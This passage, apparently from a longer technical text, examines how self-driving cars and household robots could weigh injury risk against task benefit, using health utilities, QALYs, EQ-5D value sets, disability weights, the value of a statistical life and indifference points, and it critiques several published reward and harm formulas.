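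Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 meters per second. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 meters per second and the car's by about 0.5, which is why the pedestrian is the one who gets hurt. With invented coefficients of c₀ = 4, c₁ = 0.3 and c_area = 0, the pedestrian's H is 0.24 in this collision and 0.85 if the car is moving at 20 meters per second.

The planner multiplies H by the probability of the collision, which it gets from a neural network's forecast of where everyone will move. A 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the pedestrian then gives a risk of 0.00024 at the lower speed and 0.00085 at the higher one. Because the collision probability changes along the path, the planner takes the largest product at any moment as each road user's risk from the path.

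Geisslinger and colleagues also cap the risk. A path above the cap is allowed only if no path below it is available. With an invented cap of 0.0005, the car could pass the pedestrian at 10 meters per second but not at 20. In their own example, overtaking some cyclists exceeds the cap, so the car stays behind them. The cap can't be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. They don't give a value for it. They leave that to public debate, though they suggest the safety of human drivers as a starting point.

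If at least one path meets all the planner's requirements, including the cap, the car minimizes the sum of its penalties for risk, discomfort and slow travel, so it may accept slightly more risk for a quicker journey. If no path meets them, the car minimizes only the risk penalty. That penalty is lower when the average risk is low, when risk differs little between people, and when the worst harm anyone might suffer is small. It also gives less weight to risks that people bring on themselves.

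They compared this planner with a selfish one, which protects only its own passengers, and a standard one, which ignores risk. The test used 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, with the principles weighted equally and the responsibility part switched off. The car's own risk was similar to that under the selfish planner, but pedestrians and cyclists faced noticeably less risk.

Because H is a probability, it can be multiplied and added, so a total harm of 20 over many crashes is an estimate of 20 seriously injured people. Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, report such totals for a modified version of the planner. Total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. They suspect that the weight they put on overall harm caused the increase.

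H doesn't distinguish one serious injury from another. Geisslinger and colleagues decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury, because they want to keep contested judgments about quality of life out of the car's decisions. But the planner still has to choose between paths. A path with a 10% chance of a broken thigh bone, a typical grade 3 injury, and a path with a 10% chance of death both get a harm of 0.1, so the planner treats them as equally bad, though almost nobody thinks they are. Injuries below grade 3 add nothing to H, and these would include nearly every scald from a cup of tea.

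The shortcut works when two paths differ only in how fast the car would hit the same pedestrian. Faster impacts cause more deaths as well as more serious injuries, so the path with the lower H also has the lower risk of death. It fails when the car must choose between different kinds of victim, such as a passenger behind an airbag and a cyclist, because the proportion of serious injuries that are fatal may differ between them. The remedy is to predict a separate probability for each grade of injury and give each grade a value, either as a health utility or in money.

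### Squared factorials

In *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, Pickering and Burnham (2022) give each level of severity its own value. In their scenario, a car can't avoid a crash and must hit either a rigid barrier, which endangers its occupants, or a group of pedestrians. They rate the severity of each crash from 1 to 5, based on how far the front of the car would crumple if it hit the barrier, or on the impact speed if it hit the pedestrians. Level n carries a penalty of (n!)², where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

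| Severity level n | n! | Cost (n!)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 24 | 576 |
| 5 | 120 | 14,400 |

When a crash's severity falls between two levels, the program calculates a weighted average of their penalties and multiplies it by the number of people hit. The car takes the path with the lower total.

Pickering and Burnham's only reason for the formula is that it gives severe crashes very large weights, so that the car will avoid them. Any steeply rising sequence would do that, and the choice of sequence affects who gets hurt. With squared factorials, the car would injure 24 people at level 4 to spare one at level 5, since 24 × 576 is 13,824 and one level 5 injury counts as 14,400. With plain factorials, it would injure no more than four. Pickering and Burnham didn't ask people which trade-off they would accept. They also didn't check the weights against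 deaths or disability, as Baker and colleagues did with their squares.

Their worked example also contains a slip. The car has two occupants and would strike either target at 17.32 meters per second. On their scale the barrier crash falls 70.54% of the way from level 3 to level 4, and hitting the pedestrians 37.45% of the way. Their formula gives

Barrier, two occupants: (0.7054 × 576 + 0.2946 × 36) × 2 = 833.8

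Two pedestrians: (0.3745 × 576 + 0.6255 × 36) × 2 = 476.4

Pickering and Burnham swap the two percentages, which gives 390.2 for the barrier, and conclude that the car should hit it. With the percentages correctly assigned, their method would have the car steer into the pedestrians.

The choice to hit the pedestrians depends on how the two scales are aligned. Both crashes involve two people and lie between levels 3 and 4, so any weights that rise with severity would give the same result. Level 3 means a crumple depth of about 0.58 meters for occupants and an impact at about 15.7 meters per second for pedestrians. Pickering and Burnham justify this alignment only loosely, by describing both as the point where a crash starts to become potentially fatal.

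With a third pedestrian, the choice of weights changes the car's decision. Under squared factorials, hitting all three pedestrians has a weighted harm of 714.7, less than the barrier's 833.8, so the car hits the pedestrians. Under plain factorials, the weighted harm is 38.2 for the pedestrians and 37.4 for the barrier, so the car hits the barrier.

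## Measuring how bad a burn, a broken hip or a stroke is

Pickering and Burnham chose squared factorials without asking anyone how much worse a grave injury is than a mild one. Health economists have asked patients and the public such questions for decades, because a health service choosing between hip replacements and stroke drugs has to compare their benefits. A robot's designer could take many values from that work instead of inventing them.

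Most of these values are health utilities, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Multiplying a health utility by the number of years someone spends in that state of health gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One year in full health is one QALY, and so are two years at 0.5. Cloos's scale also ran from death to optimal health, but he chose the values in between himself, while health economists derive them by asking people what they would give up to be well.

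Medical researchers often reuse published values too. *Economic evaluation of a group-based exercise program for falls prevention* used data from a trial that had not measured health utilities, so it took them from published results for similar groups of older people.

### The standard gamble

Suppose a stroke has left a man with a weak arm. An interviewer offers him an imaginary treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills him at once. The interviewer varies p until he has no preference between taking the treatment and keeping the weak arm. If that happens at an illustrative p of 0.85, the health utility of life with the weak arm is

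0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85

He would accept up to a 15% risk of death to be cured. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method with full health and death as the end points, so his answer can be used in an expected utility calculation.

The method works badly for small injuries. Someone who would take no risk of death to cure a burned hand gives the burn a health utility of 1, as if it did no harm. Someone who would take a tiny risk must then say whether that risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and few people have a clear sense of the difference.

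### The time trade-off

In a time trade-off, people say how many years of life they would give up for better health, instead of what risk they would take. *Quality of life related to fear of falling and hip fracture* (Salkeld, Cameron and colleagues, 2000) used this method with 194 Australian women aged 75 or over, most of whom had agreed to join a trial of hip protectors. Each woman heard about four imaginary women of her own age. Anne is healthy and swims regularly. Mary was badly bruised in a fall and is afraid of another. Jean has broken her hip and walks with a stick, but still lives at home. Elizabeth has broken her hip, can't wash or dress without help, and has moved to a nursing home.

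The interviewer then asked each woman to choose between ten years as Jean and a shorter time as Anne, both followed by death. (Women aged 85 or over were offered five years instead of ten.) The interviewer changed the shorter time until the woman had no preference. The health utility is x/t, where x is the time as Anne and t the time as Jean, so a woman who found three years as Anne as good as ten as Jean gave Jean's condition a value of 0.3. The average utilities were 0.67 for Mary, 0.31 for Jean and 0.05 for Elizabeth.

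Both options in a time trade-off are certain, so the answers don't measure a person's attitude to risk. A designer who uses 0.3 as a utility assumes that the same woman would also swap ten years as Jean for a gamble with a 30% chance of ten years as Anne and a 70% chance of immediate death. If she hates gambling with her life, she will refuse, and her standard gamble value for Jean's condition will be higher than 0.3.

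### Five answers and one score

Interviewing people about every condition would take too long, so researchers often use a questionnaire, most commonly EQ-5D. Its newer version, EQ-5D-5L, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. As ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom* (2026) explains, each answer is a number from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems, or unable to do the activity). The five digits describe the person's health, from 11111 for full health to 55555 for the worst state. A value set then turns the digits into a health utility by subtracting an amount for each problem.

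Someone with a scalded hand might report slight problems with usual activities and slight pain, which gives 11221. In the value set for England by Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, these answers subtract 0.050 and 0.063:

1 − 0.050 − 0.063 = 0.887

The amounts come from members of the public who did time trade-offs and similar exercises for imaginary health states. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest British study, in which 1,200 adults valued 102 states between them. A statistical model fitted to their answers estimated the value of each problem, which gave values for all 3,125 combinations. NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service should pay for, has used this value set since 27 August 2026. It never adopted the earlier value set for England, which uses the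 same arithmetic, because a government-commissioned review questioned some of the interviews and the modeling.

A household robot could ask these five questions after an accident. It could also predict the answers beforehand, and its decision model needs those predictions.

### Disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world's population loses to each disease and injury. Its disability weights run in the opposite direction from health utilities, with 0 for full health and 1 for a state equivalent to death. Researchers also obtain them differently. Since 2010 they have described two people in a few plain words and asked the public which is healthier. If respondents split evenly, the two conditions get about the same weight, and the more one-sided the answers, the further apart the weights are. Researchers then use answers to separate questions, which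 compare preventing deaths with preventing illnesses, to place the weights between 0 and 1.

Subtracting a disability weight from 1 gives a number that looks like a health utility but measures something different. Disability weights reflect how much people think a condition reduces health, which may not match how much they would give up to avoid it. A weight also can't exceed 1, so no condition counts as worse than death.

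The estimates can be very uncertain for mild conditions. In *Disability weight measurement for the severity of different diseases in Wuhan, China*, ear pain has a weight of 0.032, with an uncertainty interval from 0.004 to 0.109. A robot that used the top of that range would give avoiding an earache about 27 times as much weight as one that used the bottom.

### Published values

Some researchers calculate disability weights from injured people's own EQ-5D answers instead. *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* did this for people admitted to hospital, including 2,407 with a broken hip. In 1998, Samsa, Matchar and colleagues asked 1,261 Americans at increased risk of stroke time trade-off questions about having one. The table converts every value to a drop from full health, so a health utility of 0.31 becomes 0.69.

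| Condition | Drop from full health | Method | Respondents | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn on less than 20% of the body, short term | 0.141 | Paired comparisons | About 60,000 members of the public | Global Burden of Disease, 2013 |
| Burn on 20% of the body or more, short term | 0.314 | Paired comparisons | As above | Global Burden of Disease, 2013 |
| Treated hip fracture, long term | 0.058 | Paired comparisons | As above | Global Burden of Disease, 2013 |
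| Hip fracture, first year | 0.281 | EQ-5D | 2,407 hospital patients | *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, 2016 |
| Hip fracture, living at home | 0.69 | Time trade-off | 194 women aged 75 or over | Salkeld and colleagues, 2000 |
| Hip fracture, in a nursing home | 0.95 | Time trade-off | As above | Salkeld and colleagues, 2000 |
| Mild stroke, long term | 0.019 | Paired comparisons | About 60,000 members of the public | Global Burden of Disease, 2013 |
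| Severe stroke, long term | 0.552 | Paired comparisons | As above | Global Burden of Disease, 2013 |
| Major stroke | 0.70 | Time trade-off | 1,261 people at increased risk | Samsa and colleagues, 1998 |

The values for a broken hip range from 0.058 to 0.95. Part of this range reflects real differences in health, because someone who recovers well after surgery is in a much better state than Elizabeth. But a designer who copied the first number they found for "hip fracture" would not know which of these people it described.

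The burn categories are too broad for a tea robot. The first row includes both a palm-sized scald, which covers about 1% of the body, and a burned leg, which covers about 18%, so it probably overstates the harm from most spilled cups. Many records lack the data needed for even this rough division. *Burden of injury in childhood and adolescence in 8 European countries* left burns out of its estimates because the data included neither the area burned nor how severe the burns were.

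### Multiplying by time

On the table's figures, a mild stroke looks less serious than a small burn. The reason is that the values leave out how long each condition lasts. To compare whole injuries, the robot has to include duration:

loss = drop in health utility × time

For the scald in the tea example, take a round illustrative drop of 0.1, close to the 0.113 that the value set for England gives for slight pain and slight trouble with usual activities. If the burn takes 14 days to heal,

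0.1 × 14 days = 1.4 days = 2,016 minutes of full health

or about 0.004 QALYs. The model thus treats two weeks with the scald as equivalent to losing 2,016 minutes of healthy life. (The robot still needs a value for the cup of tea in the same unit.) A mild stroke with a weight of 0.019 costs about 69 days over ten years, nearly 50 times as much as the scald.

The loss from most injuries changes as they heal, so a more accurate model adds up the loss over successive periods. *Improved and standardized method for assessing years lived with disability after burns* calculates separate weights for the first month after a burn, the next five months, the following half-year, the second year and all later years. To use invented numbers, if a deeper burn lowered utility by 0.3 for 30 days and by 0.1 for the next 150, the total loss would be 9 + 15 = 24 days of full health.

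That research also compares each patient with other people of the same age and sex rather than with someone in full health. The choice of baseline matters especially for older people. Salkeld and colleagues' respondents had an average EQ-5D score of 0.77 before they were asked to imagine a fracture. Ten years as Jean, at 0.31, would mean a loss of 6.9 QALYs measured from full health but only 4.6 measured from 0.77. The lower figure mixes two methods, since the 0.77 comes from a questionnaire and the 0.31 from a time trade-off. But using the higher figure would count health problems the user already had, such as arthritis, as harm caused by the robot.

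The choice of source affects the robot's priorities even more. At 4.6 QALYs, a broken hip is as bad as about 1,200 scalds. With the long-term Global Burden of Disease weight of 0.058, the loss over ten years with the injury would be only 0.58 QALYs, or about 150 scalds. The patients' answers give a weight of 0.281 in the first year and 0.273 at its end. If the later weight persisted for another nine years, the total loss would be about 2.7 QALYs, or 700 scalds. In each case, a robot with limited time would split that time differently between drying the floor and cooling the tea.

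The same arithmetic can include deaths. *Ethical Implications of Social Internet of Vehicles Systems* (Silva and Iqbal, 2018) discusses a proposal that self-driving cars compare crashes by disability-adjusted life years, which add the years lost to early death to the years lived with a disability, weighted by its severity. If the victim has 40 years left to live, death counts as 40 lost years, and a treated broken hip, weighted at 0.058 for each of those years, counts as about 2.3. This corrects a defect in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, which treats an equal chance of either as equally bad. However, it also makes an old person's death count for less than a young person's, so a car that used it would tend to steer toward the old. Many of the women Salkeld and colleagues interviewed thought they had already had their fair share of life and did not want to go on living at the expense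 of the young. But they were talking about their own lives, and other old people may disagree.

### One condition, several numbers

Different methods often give the same condition different values, partly for reasons that have little to do with how bad the condition is. Standard gambles tend to give higher values than time trade-offs because many people are very reluctant to risk immediate death. People who care little about distant years will readily give up the last few years of their lives, which lowers their time trade-off values.

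The same questionnaire answers can give different health utilities depending on the value set. In *TRANSITION-LEVEL UTILITY IMPLICATIONS OF THE 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L VALUE SET*, Mumford, Candlish and colleagues scored all 3,125 states with the new British value set and with two methods that convert the answers to an older British scale. The average was 0.322 with the new value set, and 0.242 and 0.184 with the conversions. They also compared states in which one of the five problems was one level worse and the others were the same. The worse state had the higher utility in 11.4% of these cases with one of the conversions, but never with the new value set. A robot that relied on that conversion could sometimes raise its score by making its user worse off.

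Replacing the older scale also changes the value of prolonging life relative to improving it. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 past NICE decisions. The estimated QALY gain rose by 12.5% on average for cancer treatments, but fell by 37.5% for non-cancer treatments that improved patients' lives without prolonging them. The new scale gives higher values to most poor states of health and puts the values closer together. As an invented example, a treatment might raise someone's health from 0.3 to 0.6 on the old scale but from 0.5 to 0.7 on the new one. The improvement shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, while an extra year in the untreated state counts for 0.5 instead of 0.3. A robot that switched scales would likewise give more weight to preventing deaths relative to preventing disabilities.

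A shift in public opinion may explain some of the change. According to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, anxiety, depression and usual activities now have more relative weight than in the 1990s, and mobility and self-care have less. The questions and interview methods changed too, so nobody can tell how much of the change is due to opinion. Values also differ between countries. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria* puts the worst state at −0.733, compared with −0.567 in the United Kingdom.

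Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, point out that no external standard exists for checking which value set is the most accurate. A designer can at least take every value from one set that fits the user's country. This prevents a burn from looking worse than a fracture merely because the two numbers came from different methods, though it doesn't show that either number is right.

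### Patients and the public

Healthy people usually rate a disability as worse than those who live with it do. They may picture the loss and overlook how patients adapt by finding other ways to do things and other things to enjoy. Some health economists still prefer to use the public's ratings, arguing that the public pays for the health service and that patients may have adapted only by lowering their hopes.

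The evidence on injuries is mixed. The patients' EQ-5D answers implied less disability than the Global Burden of Disease weights for severe brain injuries and neck-level spinal cord injuries, as adaptation would predict, but more for 22 of 26 kinds of injury, up to 22 times as much. The two sources also measured disability differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of being a patient. In Salkeld and colleagues' study, where everyone answered the same questions, women who had broken a hip gave about the same values as women who hadn't. But they all still lived at home, so none had Elizabeth's experience of moving permanently to a nursing home.

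A household robot mainly puts one person at risk, so it has less reason than a health service to use the average opinion of taxpayers. Using that person's own values would make more sense. Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, notes that the usual methods get so little information from each respondent that a value set requires hundreds or thousands of people. He tried an online survey designed to produce a value set for each individual. A robot could offer a similar survey during setup, with the national values as a default for anyone who doesn't want to answer questions about outcomes such as paralysis.

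### Worse than death

In Salkeld and colleagues' study, 80% of the women said they would rather be dead than live as Elizabeth. In the 1998 stroke survey, the average of 0.30 for a major stroke does not describe the 45% of respondents who rated it worse than death or the 15% who would give up little or no life to avoid it.

An ordinary time trade-off can't produce a value below 0, because the shortest time in full health anyone can choose is zero. Salkeld and colleagues therefore recorded a 0 for the 80% of women who would rather be dead. For the overall average to be 0.05, the other 20% must have averaged about 0.25. If the true value for the 80% were −0.5 (an invented figure), the overall average would have been −0.35.

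Newer studies deal with this by adding ten years of full health before the bad state. Suppose someone is indifferent between six years in full health and ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state. If u is the health utility of the bad state,

6 = 10 + 10u, so u = −0.4

If a person would give up all ten of the added years, the method values the state at −1, the lowest value it allows, even if the person thinks the state is worse than that. Rowen and colleagues used a statistical model that can treat such answers as "−1 or lower".

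Negative values are dangerous in a robot's decision model. If Elizabeth's condition is worth −0.35, every further year of her life lowers the total, so the robot would score a fatal fall higher than one that put her in a nursing home. It might also have a reason not to call an ambulance. Cheng and colleagues found that 1.2% of adults living in private households in England have scores below 0 on the new British value set. It would be absurd to infer that they would all be better off dead, because the values are averages of what other people said about an imaginary state. Some rehabilitation doctors report that most patients who move to long-term care after a hip fracture adjust and have a reasonable quality of life.

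A designer should keep negative health utilities for comparing ways to relieve suffering, but prevent the robot from ever counting a death as a gain. This is better than replacing every negative value with 0, which would assign no value to relieving someone's agony if her utility rose only from −0.5 to −0.1. It would also make the robot indifferent between keeping her alive at 0 and letting her die. The user can still refuse treatment, but she, not the robot, would make that decision.

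### An hour of pain

The value set for England subtracts 0.335 for extreme pain, so an hour of it counts as losing about 20 minutes of full health. Many people would give up far more than 20 minutes at the end of their lives to avoid an hour of agony. A ten-second fright counts as losing at most ten seconds, even if the robot scores those seconds the same as being dead.

The calculation assumes that the badness of a condition is proportional to its duration. This assumption is least reliable for brief harms, because the time trade-offs behind the value sets usually describe states that last ten years. EQ-5D respondents also rate their health on the day they answer, so someone who answers the day after a painful but shallow burn may report no problems. The older version, EQ-5D-3L, is even cruder. Its British value set has no values between 0.883 and 1, so a small scald either leaves a perfect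 score unchanged or lowers it by at least 0.117.

Researchers can value short episodes by comparing them with other short episodes. They might ask someone to choose between a day with a painful burn and a gamble that results in either a normal day or a day with something much worse. They then ask a separate question to compare the worse condition with death. This way, nobody has to say whether they would risk dying to avoid a burn, although errors in the two answers can compound. A designer could also give pain its own penalty, as long as the health utility doesn't already include that pain.

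Lasting fear does show up in health scores. *Fear of Falling among Older Patients Admitted to Hospital after Falls* covers 405 patients in Vietnam. Those who were afraid of falling scored 0.15 lower on EQ-5D after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Over a year, a drop that size is equivalent to losing about 55 days of full health, or to the harm from 39 scalds. The study can't show that fear caused the whole difference, since people in worse health have more reason to be afraid of falling. Still, a robot that passes too close to someone on the stairs and leaves her afraid of falling may do more harm than one that spills her tea.

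### What the health scale can compare

The health scale works best for injuries that change how well people can move, look after themselves, do their usual activities and live without pain or anxiety. It can compare a burn, a broken hip, a stroke and a case of food poisoning in the same unit, days of full health, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance which is worse.

EQ-5D has no questions about humiliation or loss of trust. If a robot undresses someone for a bath while visitors are in the room, her mobility and pain stay the same, and her anxiety may return to normal before she answers the questionnaire. Someone who no longer believes what the robot tells her about her pills may feel well until she stops taking them.

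A questionnaire captures loss of independence only in part, because it records only what its questions cover. The questions about self-care and usual activities cover Elizabeth's inability to dress herself, but not whether she lives in her own home. Salkeld and colleagues thought the loss of independence, dignity and possessions that comes with moving to a nursing home was probably the biggest threat to the women. Their descriptions of Jean and Elizabeth also differ in what the two women can do, so the drop from 0.31 to 0.05 can't be attributed entirely to the move. A time trade-off can include the losses that come with such a move if the description mentions them.

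*A systematic review of instruments for measuring outcomes in economic evaluation* includes studies of older people that used CASP-19 and OPQOL, questionnaires that cover more than health. Their standard scores have no fixed point for death, so a designer can't multiply them by time and add the result to QALYs. Researchers have used public preferences to weight the answers to ASCOT, a British questionnaire for people who receive social care, which covers dignity and control over daily life. It would suit a care robot better than EQ-5D in this respect, but it was not designed to measure burns or fractures. A designer who used both would have to decide how many days of full health a loss of dignity is worth and avoid counting the same loss of independence twice.

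## Setting the exchange rate between harm and task benefit

On the health scale, the scald in the tea example is a loss of 2,016 minutes of full health. The tea has no value in that unit, because someone in full health already has the top score and tea can't raise it. The designer therefore has to choose an exchange rate, which is how much task benefit the model treats as equal in value to avoiding one harm. The tea example used a rate of 200 cups per scald, without justification.

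### When values can be added

A chore usually has several good and bad features. Tea can be hot or tepid and arrive quickly or slowly, and the robot may leave a puddle on the floor or burn someone. In multiattribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook, each such feature is an attribute with a utility of its own. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

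U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the utility of the first attribute on its own scale and w₁ is its weight. Once the designer fixes the scales, the weights determine every exchange rate in the model.

The weighted sum is correct only if the attributes are additively independent, meaning that a person choosing between gambles cares only about the probabilities for each attribute separately, not about which outcomes occur together. For example, a person might face two gambles. In the first, a coin toss decides which of their hands the robot burns. In the second, it decides whether the robot burns both hands or neither. Each hand has a 50% chance of a burn in either gamble, so a weighted sum with a loss of 200 per hand gives both an expected utility of −200. Most people would presumably choose the first, because they would still have one good hand to open a door or hold a phone.

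A weaker condition, utility independence, requires only that someone's preferences among gambles on one attribute stay the same whatever the fixed level of the other. If it holds in both directions, the utility of two attributes has the form

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₁₂u₁u₂

and the last term covers the interaction. If a second burned hand adds an extra loss of 300 (an invented figure), burning both costs 700. The second gamble is then worth −350 and the first is still worth −200. With more than two attributes, one extra constant fixes all the interaction terms, as long as preferences over every group of attributes are independent of the rest in the same way.

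The tea example slightly violates additive independence because a scald cancels the benefit of the tea. Some driving cases violate it more. Knox and colleagues point out that a trip may count as a success only if the car arrives without hitting anything, but a sum of utilities would give partial credit for arriving after a collision.

Adding can also go wrong within a single attribute. Suppose a designer rewards a car for the share of the route it covers. A car that always stops halfway then scores the same as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes. A tea robot rewarded equally for filling the kettle, boiling it, pouring and serving has the same defect, since two cups abandoned halfway score as much as one finished cup.

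The choice of attributes matters as much as the formula. If the designer leaves one out, the robot ignores it, and if two overlap, the robot counts the same harm twice. For example, if the penalty for a spill already includes the average injury a spill causes, a separate penalty for scalds counts some of that injury again. The designer can fix this by removing injury from the spill penalty so that it covers only the mess.

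### Injuries in dollars

A designer can avoid inventing a weight for each attribute by expressing them all in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest for self-driving cars. Governments have done this for decades. The US Department of Transportation (2024) tells applicants for funding to put dollar values on the injuries a project would prevent, the travel time it would save and the pollution it would avoid, and to add them up. It values waiting time at twice the rate of ordinary personal travel time. These published values set an exchange rate between injury and inconvenience.

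The department bases its injury prices on the value of a statistical life, which is a price for small reductions in the risk of death, not for a person. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the example of someone willing to pay $1,000 to lower her risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people each paid that, they would spend $10 million and could expect to prevent one death, so the value of a statistical life in this example is $10 million. The department's current figure, from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) as updated in March 2026, is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

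That figure comes mostly from wages. Employers have to pay more for dangerous work, and economists estimate how much more after allowing for other differences between jobs. The department considered 15 such studies, averaged the nine it found usable, and has since adjusted the result for changes in prices and incomes. It acknowledges that workers may misjudge the dangers of their jobs, in which case we can't tell from their wages what they would accept if they knew the risks. In 2016 it told analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.4 million and $13.4 million in addition to the main figure, which was then $9.6 million.

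Researchers have no wage data detailed enough to price every kind of injury, so the department uses estimates from health economics of the share of their remaining quality-adjusted life that injured people lose. It averages these shares within each grade of the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale and uses each average as the fraction of the value of a statistical life assigned to that grade. A table in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the agency that regulates trucks and buses, multiplies the same fractions by a value of a statistical life of $14.2 million.

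| Worst injury | Fraction of a statistical life | Value of preventing it | Equivalent number of minor injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 1 |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 16 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 35 |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 89 |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 198 |
| 6, unsurvivable | 1 | $14,200,000 | 333 |

These numbers show how much worse one injury level is than another, which severity grades alone do not, and they differ greatly from Pickering and Burnham's squared factorials. A car using the department's fractions would injure at most two people at level 4 to spare one person a level 5 injury, while a car using the squared factorials would injure up to 24. The comparison is rough because the two scales define their levels differently, but a factor of 12 is too large for the definitions to explain.

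FMCSA also adds the financial costs of a crash, such as medical care and lost work, to the value of the lost health. A robot designer who wants the full cost of an injury should do the same, after checking that the health values don't already include those costs.

For a scald, the table's figure is probably too high. A palm-sized scald is usually a grade 1 injury, but $42,600 is an average over everyone whose worst injury is minor. A designer could instead price the scald by its duration. If someone has 40 years to live and each is worth the same, $14.2 million comes to $355,000 a year, or about 68 cents a minute. At that price, 2,016 minutes of full health are worth about $1,360. (This is a simplification, because the department's fractions discount future years.)

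Suppose the drinker would pay $3 for a hot cup of tea. Starting from the same $14.2 million, one scald equals about 454 cups if the designer prices it by duration, or 14,200 cups if the designer uses the average for minor injuries.

Another problem with using money is that people have different amounts of it. The department uses one value for the whole country, whatever the age or income of the people at risk. If a designer combined that value for injuries with what each customer would pay for tea, a rich man who would pay $30 a cup would get a rate of 45 cups per scald. His robot would accept ten times as much risk per cup as the robot of someone who would pay $3, even though he burns just as easily. The designer should either use average prices for both injuries and tea or ask the same person to value both.

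The value of a statistical life also applies only to small risks. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and the department warns against using a constant value once the yearly payment becomes a large part of someone's income. The risk from one cup is tiny, but at the example's 1 in 1,000 chance of a scald per cup, someone who drinks three cups a day would average about 1.1 scalds a year. At $1,360 per scald, avoiding them would be worth nearly $1,500 a year, which is a lot for someone living on a small pension.

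### Minutes of health per cup

The designer can set the rate without using dollars by deciding how many minutes of full health a hot cup is worth. If a cup is worth ten minutes, the scald's harm equals the benefit of about 202 cups (2,016 ÷ 10), which is almost exactly the loss in the original example. If a cup is worth one minute, the harm equals the benefit of 2,016 cups.

Few people have considered how many minutes of life they would give up for a cup of tea, so they can easily answer how long they would wait for one instead. Someone might say ten minutes because she would wait that long for the kettle. But waiting doesn't remove ten minutes from her life, since she can read or look out of the window. Perhaps those minutes are only a fifth less enjoyable than they would otherwise have been. The wait is then equivalent to losing two minutes of full health, and if ten minutes is the longest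 she would wait, the scald is equal to 1,008 cups.

The money figures provide a rough check on the exchange rate. At 68 cents a minute, a cup worth ten minutes of full health comes to $6.75, more than most people would pay for tea in their own kitchen. A cup worth one minute comes to 68 cents, which seems low for someone who can't make it herself. Together, these comparisons suggest that a rate of 20 or 20,000 cups per scald would need a special explanation, such as a drinker with unusually fragile skin.

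### The indifference point

Whatever the unit, a designer can check the exchange rate by working out the indifference point, which was 1 in 201 in the original tea example. Let b be the benefit if the task goes well and L the loss if it causes harm, both measured against doing nothing. If the probability of harm is p, acting is exactly as good as doing nothing when

(1 − p) × b − p × L = 0

Multiplying out gives b = p(b + L), so

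p = b / (b + L)

At any higher probability of harm, the model prefers doing nothing. When the loss is much larger than the benefit, the indifference point is close to b/L, so doubling the loss roughly halves the risk the robot will accept. The formula gives these results for the rates so far:

| Basis for the rate (illustrative) | Loss from a scald, in cups | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 1 in 201 |
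| A cup is worth ten minutes of full health | 202 | 1 in 203 |
| A cup is worth $3, scald priced by duration | 454 | 1 in 455 |
| A cup is worth two minutes of full health | 1,008 | 1 in 1,009 |
| A cup is worth one minute of full health | 2,016 | 1 in 2,017 |
| A cup is worth $3, scald priced as an average minor injury | 14,200 | 1 in 14,201 |

At the example's scald risk of 1 in 1,000, serving hot tea is better than serving nothing for the first three rates and worse for the last three.

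People can judge the last column much more easily than a utility of −200. A tea drinker can say whether she would keep a robot that scalded someone once in every 201 cups. If she would not, the loss assigned to a scald is too small or the benefit assigned to tea is too large. The indifference point compares doing the task with doing nothing, so it is the highest risk the robot would tolerate if it had no safer way to do the task.

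The check exposes a strange rate in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), where a simulated car gets +25 for reaching its destination, −10 for hitting another vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Leaving the road carries the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian. With 0 for staying parked, the indifference point for pedestrians is 25/(25 + 15), or 62.5%. By these numbers alone, the car should set off even if it would hit someone on six trips out of ten. The calculation is rough because the reward also has terms for speed, progress and smoothness, and safe reinforcement learning often uses a separate constraint that can limit collisions when the penalties wouldn't. But then the constraint determines how much risk the car takes, and the −15 is a poor measure of how bad it is to hit a pedestrian.

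### An audit of driving rewards

In their audit of driving rewards, Knox and colleagues used the same test to check whether researchers' numbers made sense. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning conferences and journals, and chose ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function and the other parts of the problem, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for a successful trip, and for the crash halfway and the parked car compared earlier.

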